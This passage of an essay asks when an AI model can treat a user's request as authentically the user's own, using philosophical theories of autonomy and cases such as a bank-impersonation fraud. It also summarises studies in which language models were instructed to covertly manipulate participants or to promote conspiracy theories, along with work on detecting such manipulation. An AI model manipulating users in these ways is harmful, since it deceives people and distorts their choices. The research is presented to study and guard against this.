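But nothing in his request suggests that he is divided. He may be proud of his new generosity and hope to become more generous still, in which case he passes the test. The woman passes too, because she has no reservations about wanting to protect her savings or move them. She is mistaken about who owns a bank account, and she can't discover that by examining her desires. People endorse desires that rest on false beliefs as firmly as any others, so this test doesn't protect against misinformation.

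It is also unclear what endorsing a desire involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "identifying" with a desire could mean merely acknowledging it as part of oneself, but an addict can do that with a craving. If it means approving of the desire, the standard is too high, since people disapprove of many traits that are plainly their own. Partly because of such objections, Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person identify with the desire. On his revised view, autonomy involves being able to ask whether one identifies with it. The man may well be able to ask this and not have done so for a year.

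Another objection is that a desire about a desire has no obvious authority. If it needs a further desire to endorse it, so does that one, and the regress never ends. Frankfurt first answered that a person can stop the regress with a decisive commitment. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness about the motive or resistance to it. That stops the regress, but it also makes the test easiest to pass for people who have been thoroughly manipulated.

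### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele built a case around this weakness in a 1995 book. Ann and Beth are academics, and Ann works much harder. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so psychologists find that Ann's "peculiar hierarchy of values" makes her so industrious, and neuroscientists implant the same hierarchy in Beth and erase every competing value. As *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* retells the case, Beth also acquires Ann's endorsement of these values, and both women fully support their way of life when they reflect on it critically. A test based only on Beth's present state of mind must therefore give her the same result as Ann.

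Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as holding that if someone wholeheartedly wants what they do, then "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided the desire fits well enough with the rest of their mind. Mele disagrees, citing cases in which manipulators give an exceptionally kind woman a killer's values overnight. Most people hesitate to blame her for what she does the next morning. Wenzel, in *Manipulated Agents*, a review of Mele's 2019 book, suggests that Frankfurt could say she doesn't really identify with her new desires, because she isn't herself that day. Wenzel doesn't know whether Frankfurt would accept this reply, which works only by relying on how she came to have those desires.

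A different defence is that implanted values leave a person unable to reflect on them. Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009) attributes a version of this to David Shoemaker, and answers that a manipulator needn't remove anyone's capacity for reflection. The manipulator can place the new values at the centre of the person's identity, so that she uses them to judge everything else and rarely questions them. A closed group seems to work in much the same way. If its members have taught the man that generosity to the group makes a life worthwhile, he can reflect on his marriage for hours and conclude each time that it was holding him back.

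Neuroscientists changed Beth overnight and she had no say in it, whereas the man kept going back for a year and could have argued or left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have explored how such extreme cases relate to everyday manipulation. Mele's condition for excusing someone covers only sudden and radical changes that the person didn't consent to, so it doesn't clearly apply to the man. It is also a condition for moral responsibility, which is a separate question from whether an assistant should act on his preference. His wife might reasonably blame him for leaving and also think that an assistant shouldn't have helped him do it. Beth's case shows that endorsing a preference isn't enough to make it one's own, but the man's endorsement may still count for something.

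### How the preference arose

If Ann and Beth differ only in their pasts, a test has to take the past into account. Weimer describes two such tests proposed by John Christman. In 1991 Christman held that a desire is autonomous if the person approved of how it developed, or would have approved, and if this approval didn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. By 2007 he was asking instead how the person would react now. On this test, a desire isn't autonomous if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on it at length, with an adequate description of how she came to have it.

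This test works well for the bank call. Once the woman learns that her wish to move the money came from a fraudster's lies, she will reject it. The result is less clear if the false warning came from a worried friend who believed it. Learning that a friend persuaded her wouldn't alienate her from the wish, since people often act on friends' advice. She would reject it only if she learned that the warning was false, so the test detects her mistake only if an "adequate" description of the wish's history includes that fact.

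The man knows what will happen to his money, but he may not know how the group won him over. If he found out that members had agreed in advance when to praise him and when to go quiet, he might feel sick about it and go home. Or he might shrug and say that they saw he was lost and did what was needed. Weimer argues that Christman's later test will struggle with cases like Beth's because a person reacts to her history with the mind she has now. Beth may well be grateful to the neuroscientists, since they gave her the values she judges them by.

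Mele's test depends less on the person's reaction. In the version Weimer quotes, a person's value is inauthentic if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and as a result she is practically unable to get rid of it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her own values. Beth's values clearly fail this test. The man heard the praise, noticed the coldness, and could have thought about both, so the group probably did not bypass his judgment altogether. But its members did remove most of the people who might have helped him use it. It is hard to tell from his messages whether he could still give up his new values.

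The main difficulty for any test based on history is that everyone's values come from influences they didn't choose, such as their parents, first language and schooling. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* concludes that autonomy can't require creating one's values from nothing, since then no one would have it, and need only require the capacity to assess them critically. That capacity is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough to show that a preference is the person's own, because Beth has it too.

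Mele's 2025 paper suggests a better answer. In his example, Mickey is a kind little boy, not yet old enough to be responsible for his values. One night manipulators replace them with those of a little rascal, and the next day he gleefully does something unkind. Michael McKenna argues that young children like Mickey get their first values by luck, so it can't matter where those values came from. Mele still thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, because the boy had begun to learn from the results of his behaviour, his old values were very different, and he would hardly have acted unkindly if the manipulators had left him alone. If Mele is right, interfering with a person's existing values can matter even if the person never chose those values.

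The method used to change a preference doesn't by itself settle whether the preference is the person's own. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who wants to be less distractible at work and undergoes conditioning to make himself want to work. Conditioning produced his new motive, but it doesn't seem alien because he chose the process for his own reasons. A novice who enters a monastery to care less about possessions resembles Hansel. The man who joined the group resembles Hansel only if he joined to become the sort of person it has made him, and most people who join such groups are probably looking for company.

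A process that someone freely chose can leave her with a desire she no longer controls. In another of Mele's examples, Alice, an addiction researcher, deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous, but can't stop wanting the drug. Mele concludes that a desire can develop autonomously and then stop being autonomous. An assistant would miss this possibility if it recorded the man's free choice to join and treated that choice as covering everything afterwards.

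Some philosophers go further and say that people aren't autonomous if they live under others' command, however freely they chose to. This would disqualify both the man's preference for life in the group and the wishes of a nun who has taken a vow of obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a rule risks reserving autonomy for ways of life that fit a particular theory's values. An AI assistant shouldn't adopt it, because its millions of users include people of every religion and none.

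Mele also argues for a negative requirement, that a person must lack a history of certain kinds of manipulation but needn't have a history of the right kind. Mele's reason concerns imaginary beings who come into existence fully formed, but the approach also suits an assistant. Hardly anyone could prove that their love of sailing or their religious faith developed properly, and an assistant shouldn't ask them to. It can more reasonably look for specific things that went wrong.

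### Sour grapes and unjust conditions

People can also lose a desire without anyone setting out to change them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which shift to fit whatever options a person has. He contrasted the fox, whose desire changes without his awareness, with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did. Elster thought adaptive preferences were a serious problem for utilitarianism. If people stop wanting what they can't have, a policy of satisfying preferences won't count their going without it as a loss.

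In a literal reading of the sour grapes fable, the fox has changed his belief about the grapes, and tasting one would correct it. But a woman who grew up where girls couldn't attend school may sincerely not want an education, and knowing exactly what schools teach might not change that. She may also endorse her preference and not feel alienated from how she came to have it, because everyone she admires lives the same way.

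David Enoch argued in 2020 that injustice is what undermines autonomy in cases like hers. Adaptation by itself may be irrational, but that needn't matter morally or politically. We all adapt to getting older, and we don't distrust a sixty-year-old's contentment with a slower life. But if an injustice shaped what she wants, her consent to the arrangement doesn't carry its usual weight. Otherwise, people who treat someone unjustly for long enough could use her acceptance to justify it.

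Enoch's view clearly applies to the bank call, since fraud is an injustice and it produced the woman's request. Whether it applies to the man depends on whether the group wronged him by praising him insincerely and keeping other people away from him. Philosophers disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the wrongness of manipulation. The view also covers a vast number of preferences, because injustice has influenced what most people expect from work, marriage and the state. An assistant that discounted all of those preferences would fail the requirement to leave most adults in charge of their lives. Enoch's argument is more persuasive as a reason not to let wrongdoers use a victim's consent as an excuse than as a rule for deciding which requests to carry out.

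### What an informed person would want

The economist John Harsanyi focused on the mistakes behind a preference rather than on where it came from. In a 1977 essay, he distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In the bank call, the woman's manifest preference is to move the money. Her true preference is to leave it where it is, because that is what she would do if she knew the actual risk to each account.

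Richard Brandt (1979) proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy for testing whether a person's desires would survive full consideration of the facts. The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at moments when it could make a difference. Brandt considered desires that fade as a result irrational. His list of suspect desires included some that depend on false beliefs and others that come from exaggerated responses to early deprivation. The procedure requires more than knowing the facts. This matters for the man, who knows that his letter will hurt his children, but only as one knows a statistic. If every day for a month he pictured his daughter reading it, he might stop wanting to send it.

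The desire might also survive Brandt's procedure. People do leave families knowing very well what it will be like for them, and a desire that manipulators have planted deeply enough could outlast any amount of vivid information. The procedure removes desires that depend on ignorance or inattention, but that gives us no reason to expect every manipulated desire to depend on them.

Another problem is that a fully informed person may no longer need what the actual person needs. Someone who knows everything, for example, has no use for a guidebook. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by asking what the informed version of a person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to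 want clear fluids. The informed version works like an adviser who shares the person's concerns and has better evidence.

David Sobel (1994) doubted that anyone could occupy this adviser's position. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like to live, and what some lives are like depends on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish life led in ignorance of the wider world. Someone who has already tried out a hundred modern lives can't experience that life as the Amish do. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives and restoring everything at the end doesn't obviously help, since suddenly remembering all those lives might leave the adviser unfit to judge.

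Connie Rosati (1995) asked why the adviser should have any authority even if one could exist. Absorbing that much information, and developing the imagination to appreciate it, would change someone's personality. The man has little reason to obey a stranger merely because the stranger used to be him. Rosati also pointed out that the same facts could lead him to opposite conclusions, depending on the order in which he learns them. If he hears from his children before the group's leaders, he may find the leaders callous. If he hears from the leaders first, they can tell him to expect tears and to see the tears as a family's way of holding on, and his children's distress will then seem to confirm what the leaders said.

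A defender could count only the preferences that a person would reach whatever reasonable order they learned the facts in. This would give a clear answer for the woman, because once she knows who controls the new account, the order in which she learned the other facts hardly matters. It may give no answer for the man. The objections from Sobel and Rosati are therefore much less damaging when a person is wrong about a few facts than when they are choosing between whole ways of living.

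Even deciding whether a preference is "informed" requires a value judgment. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a person's preferences don't settle what counts as full information, or which conditions are distorting enough to exclude. Whoever applies the test has to bring in views about human flourishing from elsewhere. That seems right in general, though the bank call requires only the view that people should know who is getting their money.

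### Asking people to reflect

Researchers have begun to build AI systems that draw out considered preferences and values. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had people talk with a language model about how an AI agent should behave. Participants first comment on a varied set of examples. The model then suggests features they may be relying on and others they might consider, and they say whether each one matters. If their views have shifted, they go back over the examples. Finally, they judge the new example that the system classifies with the least confidence, and a language model uses the whole conversation to evaluate further cases on each person's behalf.

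In the first study, 21 participants at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully. The system predicted their judgments with 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective conversation and 50% for guessing. In the second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and the two systems scored 65% and 53%, respectively. These gains are modest, but the system used very few examples. In the car study, a small neural network reached 79% after training on 30 of a participant's own answers, five times as many examples as the system used.

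Neither study involved anyone with false beliefs, which matter most in the bank call. The researchers explained each environment thoroughly beforehand so that disagreements would reflect opinions and not misunderstandings, which was good experimental design. They also measured success by agreement with the labels participants gave after the conversation, so a system that talked people into a view and then predicted it would also score well. The suggested features did lead several participants to revise their definitions of respect. Those participants may have been learning what they cared about, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures.

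The way the system chooses its questions creates a further problem. Blair and colleagues measure its uncertainty about an example as

U = 1 − |p(aligned) − p(misaligned)|

where the two terms are the probabilities the model gives to each label. An example it rates 50–50 scores 1, and one it rates 95–5 scores 0.1. This is an efficient way to learn someone's opinions, but it directs questions to places where the person has been unclear. The woman on the phone is very clear. A system that stops asking once it can predict her answers would stop early.

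She might still benefit from the conversation. If the assistant asked why she wanted to make the transfer, she would say she wanted to keep her money safe, and the assistant could then check whether the transfer would do that. The man would explain that he has found people who need him. His reflection would tell the assistant more about his new values but not where they came from.

Edelman and colleagues want models of people's values that exclude mere impulses, slogans and social pressure. They hope these "thick models of value" will help distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation. Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about hard questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It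 looks for what they pay attention to when they choose, and leaves out anything they want only as a means to something else. One participant might start with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and end up caring that the girl can talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and these judgments form a graph showing which values people consider wiser in each situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

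That is an impressive level of agreement on a divisive subject, but people can find a process fair even if it hasn't identified what is authentically theirs. Participants were also advising a stranger, with no savings at stake and nobody on the phone telling them what to say. Applied to the woman, the method would probably set aside the transfer as a mere means and keep her concern for security. That separation is useful, but someone would still have to find out that the new account is a fraud. The man's preference would be accepted as his own, because generosity and loyalty are the kind of values the interview is meant to identify.

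Relying on outsiders to judge his wisdom would replace the group's influence with the majority's. Most outsiders would probably deny that he grew wiser by putting the group before his children, but many would say the same of a monk. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and they list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them.

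### What each test needs to know

The table applies the three families of test to these cases. "Pass" means that the preference counts as the person's own. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the theories.

| Case | Present endorsement | History | Informed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank call | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The same transfer after a friend's honest mistake | Pass | Pass, unless the history includes the fact that the warning was false | Fail |
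| The group | Pass | Depends on how he would react, and on whether he could still change his mind | Pass on the plain facts; unclear if he must vividly appreciate both lives |
| Beth | Pass | Probably pass for Christman, fail for Mele | Probably pass |
| The fox | Pass | Fail for Elster, pass for Enoch | Fail if the grapes are sweet |
| The addict who hates the craving | Fail | Fail for Christman | May pass for Brandt, fail for Railton |

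Endorsement is the easiest for an assistant to check, because it can ask the person, but a manipulator can also arrange the answer most easily. To judge how the preference formed, the assistant needs to know what happened to the person over months or years, and the person may not know the important parts. To judge an informed preference, it needs the relevant facts and a prediction of how the person would respond to them. For the woman, it needs one fact about a bank account, and anyone could predict her response. For the man, it might have to predict how he would compare two lives after experiencing both.

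Disagreements between the tests can help an assistant work out what has gone wrong. If someone endorses a request but would drop it on learning a particular fact, the problem is a false belief, and the assistant can look for that fact without questioning the person's values. If someone doesn't endorse the desire they are acting on, they may be under pressure or acting out of habit, and more information is unlikely to help. The man firmly endorses his request and his beliefs are accurate, so the worrying history behind the preference is the only evidence against it. An assistant that sees only the past year's messages may know less of that history than his wife does.

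## Estimating how likely it is that a preference has been distorted

An assistant usually has to act without knowing how its user came to want something. It didn't hear the caller tell the woman about the thieves or see the group turn cold toward the man. But it can still estimate the chance that someone has distorted a request by starting with how common such distortion is and adjusting for the signs in the particular case. It also helps to know how often attempts to influence people succeed, because a kind of influence that rarely works is unlikely to explain what someone wants.

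### Influence on choices and intentions

Some of the clearest evidence about choices comes from dark patterns, which are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard for them to express what they actually prefer. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) studied their effects on American consumers by offering them a data protection and identity theft plan. According to slides published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), 11% of the control group accepted, compared with 26% of people shown a mild dark pattern and 42% of those shown an aggressive one. Counting people who quit the experiment partway as refusing lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%.

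These rates also say something about each person who accepted. Out of every 100 people in the aggressive group, 37 took the plan. If the design put nobody off, 11 of them would have taken it anyway, so the other 26, or 70% of those who accepted, did so because of the design. If it did put some people off, the share is higher. In general, when a proportion p₀ of people choose something without an influence and p₁ choose it with the influence, the share of choosers whom the influence moved is at least

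(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The share can be much smaller. In 2020 Sahil Loomba and colleagues asked 8,000 people in Britain and the United States whether they would accept a COVID-19 vaccine. Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* reports that 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said at first that they definitely would. Misinformation from social media lowered these figures by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points, relative to factual information. The researchers measured intentions and didn't observe whether anyone later refused a vaccine. Most people who were unsure after reading the misinformation had probably been unsure before.

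*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments by Google DeepMind on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third of them first read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

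The results varied greatly by subject. Among people who began on the opposite side about the funds, 65% switched after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 35% who switched after reading the cards. For supplements, the figures were 55% and 46%, and the model instructed not to deceive did no better than the cards. Participants in the finance experiment could also keep a real bonus of about £1 or invest it in the strategy they had chosen. Of those who had talked with the manipulative model, 62% invested some of it, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards.

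The table applies the formula to these experiments. The last column gives the minimum share of people with each outcome whom the influence moved.

| Influence | Outcome | Comparison group | After the influence | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive dark pattern | Accepted the plan | 11% | 37% | 70% |
| Mild dark pattern | Accepted the plan | 11% | 25% | 56% |
| Manipulative AI, finance | Switched funds | 35% | 65% | 46% |
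| Manipulative AI, public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 49% | 36% |
| Manipulative AI, health | Switched supplements | 46% | 55% | 16% |
| Vaccine misinformation, Britain | Would not "definitely" accept | 46% | 52% | 12% |

The AI rows probably understate the model's whole effect, because the cards were one-sided too. Even so, the range is too wide for an assistant to use a single figure for everyone who has been exposed to manipulation. It would need evidence about the particular kind of influence, and it would need to know that its user had been exposed to it.

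### Donations, votes and opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much real money people donated after a text conversation. The 2,888 participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, talked with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or had a conversation on a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised an average of 6.6 pence more per person, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

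Their experiments on opinions followed the same pattern. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI models moved their ratings about 14 points further than a neutral chat did, while elite competitive debaters moved them about 8. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

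Studies of voting have found similar fading. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, and one in 25 Americans, changed how they said they would vote after talking with a partisan chatbot. A third to a half of the persuasive effect remained a month later. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, pointed out that stated intentions are not the same as actual votes.

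The woman on the phone would get little help from her belief fading, because the caller needs her to believe the story for only a few minutes and she can't take the money back afterward. The group has to keep the man persuaded for much longer, but its members see him constantly and can renew their influence whenever it weakens.

### Being moved and being distorted

These experiments measure how much people changed their minds. But influence can correct a distortion as well as cause one. If the woman learns from the assistant who owns the new account and cancels the transfer, the assistant has changed her mind completely, and her preference is less distorted than before.

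*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed that the size of a change in belief doesn't reveal whether it is a distortion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People whose model argued for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it. So when a user says that someone explained everything clearly, an assistant shouldn't take that as evidence that the user wasn't misled.

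Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in political conversations. The number of checkable claims a persuader made strongly predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. Likewise, we can't tell from the amount donated whether people were well informed or misled. Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. If those facts were right, the extra 21 pence may be closer to what people would give if they were well informed. If some were wrong, part of that money came from a distortion.

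One way to separate the two is to correct the false claims and see whether people return to their earlier views. Costello and colleagues did this, and the corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy belief. That is good evidence of distortion, because people dropped the belief once they had better information. Like the informed-preference test, though, this test doesn't help with the man.

Researchers can also disclose the influence in advance, much as in Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test, but the results of two recent studies conflict. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people evidence against a conspiracy theory lowered their belief in it by 9.1 points even after announcing that it would try to persuade them, and the researchers didn't detect that the announcement weakened this effect. An AI that had to argue without evidence did much worse. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency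 for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before talking to it changed their views less than a control group on all 60 of the British policy issues covered.

The difference may be due to how much the researchers disclosed, since reading a chatbot's instructions is more alarming than hearing that it wants to persuade you. Disclosure may also weaken the effect of good evidence less than that of political advocacy. Either way, someone who resists persuasion after a disclosure hasn't necessarily avoided a distortion, because people can reject a sound argument when they dislike the motives of whoever is making it.

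Asking people whether something influenced them is less reliable still. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* reports an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots put product advertisements in their answers. Even when the chatbot disclosed its advertising, half of the participants said they hadn't noticed any. The advertisements made the chatbot 3–4% worse at many tasks, yet many participants preferred the answers that contained them.

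### Reasons to doubt that influence is so powerful

Outside experiments, people can ignore whoever is trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

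The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, while the open one had a whole conversation on the subject, so the two groups probably received very different amounts of argument. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding an influence weakens it. A difference in the amount of argument would fit the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that the number of claims matters so much. When they limited AI to messages of human length at human writing speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The eight-week experiment does show that a chatbot has little effect on political opinion if its users mostly talk to it about other things.

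Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, political campaigns and intelligence agencies could already use it, and we should be able to see the results. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be harder to turn this ability into real-world influence.

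Comparisons with advertising don't help much in estimating how likely it is that a preference has been distorted. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a single message in such a campaign can have only a modest effect, so a model could be several times more persuasive and still change few minds.

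The evidence that misinformation changes what people intend to do is also weaker than is often assumed. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from several experiments that the average effect on intentions is small. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which seeing one true or false item about vaccination made no significant difference to people's willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine.

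These are good reasons for an assistant not to suspect distortion just because its user has seen advertisements or read something false, but they give it much less reason to trust the woman's request. She answered the phone and is still listening, so the caller has the kind of conversation that moved people most in the eight-week experiment. She also had no settled opinion that morning about whether thieves were in her account, so she may be easier to persuade than people who have held a view on economic policy for years. Fraud can also be profitable when it fails on most people. If a caller reaches 10,000 people and persuades ten, the average effect is a tenth of a percentage point, which an experiment with a few thousand participants would be unlikely to detect.

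None of the experiments closely resembles what happened to the man. The longest lasted eight weeks and used a chatbot that people could close, while the group had a year to influence him and was nearly his only company. The eight-week result therefore doesn't show that his new values are his own, nor does the donation result show that the group could easily have produced them.

### How common the bank call is

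UK Finance's count of 6,016 British cases in 2025 gives a rough starting rate for the woman's kind of fraud. Britain has about 55 million adults, so criminals posing as police or bank staff took money from about one adult in 9,000 that year, with an average loss of about £9,200. The rate per payment is far lower, since most adults make many payments a year.

The count leaves out people who never reported what happened, and they may have strong reasons not to. Zhang, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *International Students and Scams*, surveyed 48 international students in the United States and interviewed nine of them. Some students may avoid reporting a loss because they have to show that they can support themselves to stay in the country. The British count also covers only one type of fraud. To catch every distorted payment, an assistant must also look for fake investments, romance scams,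 honest mistakes like the worried friend's, and many other cases.

Starting rates can also change quickly. British cases of this fraud fell by about 80% between 2021 and 2025, so an assistant that still relied on the 2021 rate would overestimate the danger about fivefold. If criminals find that AI agents are easy targets, the rate could rise again just as quickly.

### Warning signs

The assistant can make a better estimate than the average rate, because the woman's request has unusual features. She wants to send nearly all her money immediately to an account she has never paid before. If she had left her savings untouched for years, the request is also a sudden change from what she wanted last week. If the caller has told her to keep the transfer secret, she may mention this or refuse to say what the transfer is for.

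Urgency and official impersonation came up repeatedly in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Scammers posed as government officials and played on students' fear of deportation, and the urgency could keep students talking to them for longer. But a student with a real visa deadline will also write urgent messages to an assistant. Someone may pay a stranger a large sum for a car, or keep a transfer secret because it is for a surprise party. Each sign is evidence of distortion only to the extent that it is more common among distorted requests than among sound ones.

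The same signs fit the man poorly. He has probably given the group smaller amounts before, so the group isn't a new payee, and he has no deadline. His wishes have changed completely in a year but perhaps very little from month to month, so a system that compares this month with last month may detect nothing odd. Isolation is the most visible sign in his case, because his calendar and messages would show less and less contact with family and old friends. But those records would look much the same if he had moved abroad or left an unhappy marriage.

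### How well systems detect the signs

*GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems recognise requests that are risky for older people. It draws on 25 incident reports, 1,000 posts from an online forum about caring for elderly relatives, and earlier research. It treats secrecy, urgency and susceptibility to scams as signs of greater risk. Its benchmark has 6,498 prompts, half of them unsafe. Existing safety filters caught 6% to 38% of the unsafe prompts. After the researchers trained one of them, Llama Guard 3, for this task, it classified 96.2% of prompts correctly.

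The low scores make sense, because most filters look for harmful content, and a request to move savings to a new account contains none. When Fan and colleagues asked language models directly whether prompts were risky, the best recognised up to 95% of the risky ones, but the models often gave unsafe answers to the same prompts. GPT-5.1 answered safely 56% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 90% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the result suggests that an assistant can recognise a warning sign when asked about it and still carry on with the task.

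These scores don't directly measure how well a system detects distortion, because the benchmark covers every kind of danger to an older user. For example, a question about repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark counts as unsafe. A language model wrote most of the prompts and made the safe versions by removing whatever had made the originals risky, so real requests are probably harder to sort into safe and unsafe.

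Detecting manipulation in a conversation is harder still when the case isn't obvious. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on difficult ones. People struggled with the difficult examples too. Experts and laypeople agreed about as often as chance would produce, scoring −0.05 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts and the model scored 0.15.

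Finding a tactic also doesn't show that it worked. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two versions were about equally good at changing minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The model may have used these appeals when people were already resisting, or the appeals may have put people off. If the assistant could read the caller's messages and found them full of threats, it would have strong evidence that someone tried to manipulate the woman, but weaker evidence that the attempt explains what she wants.

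### From an alarm to a probability

When distorted requests are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is distorted, and that a detector catches 90% of the distorted requests and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. These figures are invented. The table compares this case with one in which 1 request in 20 is distorted.

| Out of 100,000 requests | 1 in 1,000 distorted | 1 in 20 distorted |
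|---|---|---|
| Distorted requests | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 1,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4% | 70% |
| Distorted requests with no alarm | 10 | 500 |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the first, there are so many sound requests that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces 22 false alarms for every correct one, so a flagged request has about a 4% chance of being distorted. If acting on it could lose someone their savings, that chance might justify a quick question, but it would be a poor reason to refuse.

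The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (share of distorted requests flagged ÷ share of sound requests flagged)

The fraction here is 90 ÷ 2, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 45. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become 45 to 999, a probability of about 4%, and starting odds of 1 to 19 become 45 to 19, or about 70%.

Warning signs can raise the starting rate in the same way. Suppose that 95% of distorted requests involve a new payee, compared with 10% of sound ones, and that 60% of distorted requests are urgent, compared with 10% of sound ones. The first sign multiplies the odds of distortion by 9.5 and the second by 6. Together they multiply them by 57, which raises a rate of 1 in 1,000 to slightly more than 1 in 20.

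But this assumes that the two signs are unrelated, and in sound requests they often occur together. Someone who is buying a house has a new payee and a deadline for the same reason. If half of sound payments to new payees are urgent, then 5% of sound requests show both signs instead of 1%. Seeing both then multiplies the odds by only about 11, so the rate rises to about 1 in 90. At that rate, an alarm from the detector is right about a third of the time. If the detector raised its alarm because the payee was new and the request was urgent, the assistant can't also use those facts to raise the starting rate, because that would count them twice.

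Benchmark scores can mislead for the same reason. Half of the prompts in the test by Fan and colleagues were unsafe, a far higher share than a bank's assistant would see. If their trained filter made mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe prompts, it would wrongly flag 3.8% of safe ones. If only 1 in 1,000 prompts were unsafe, about 2.5% of the prompts it flagged would actually be unsafe.

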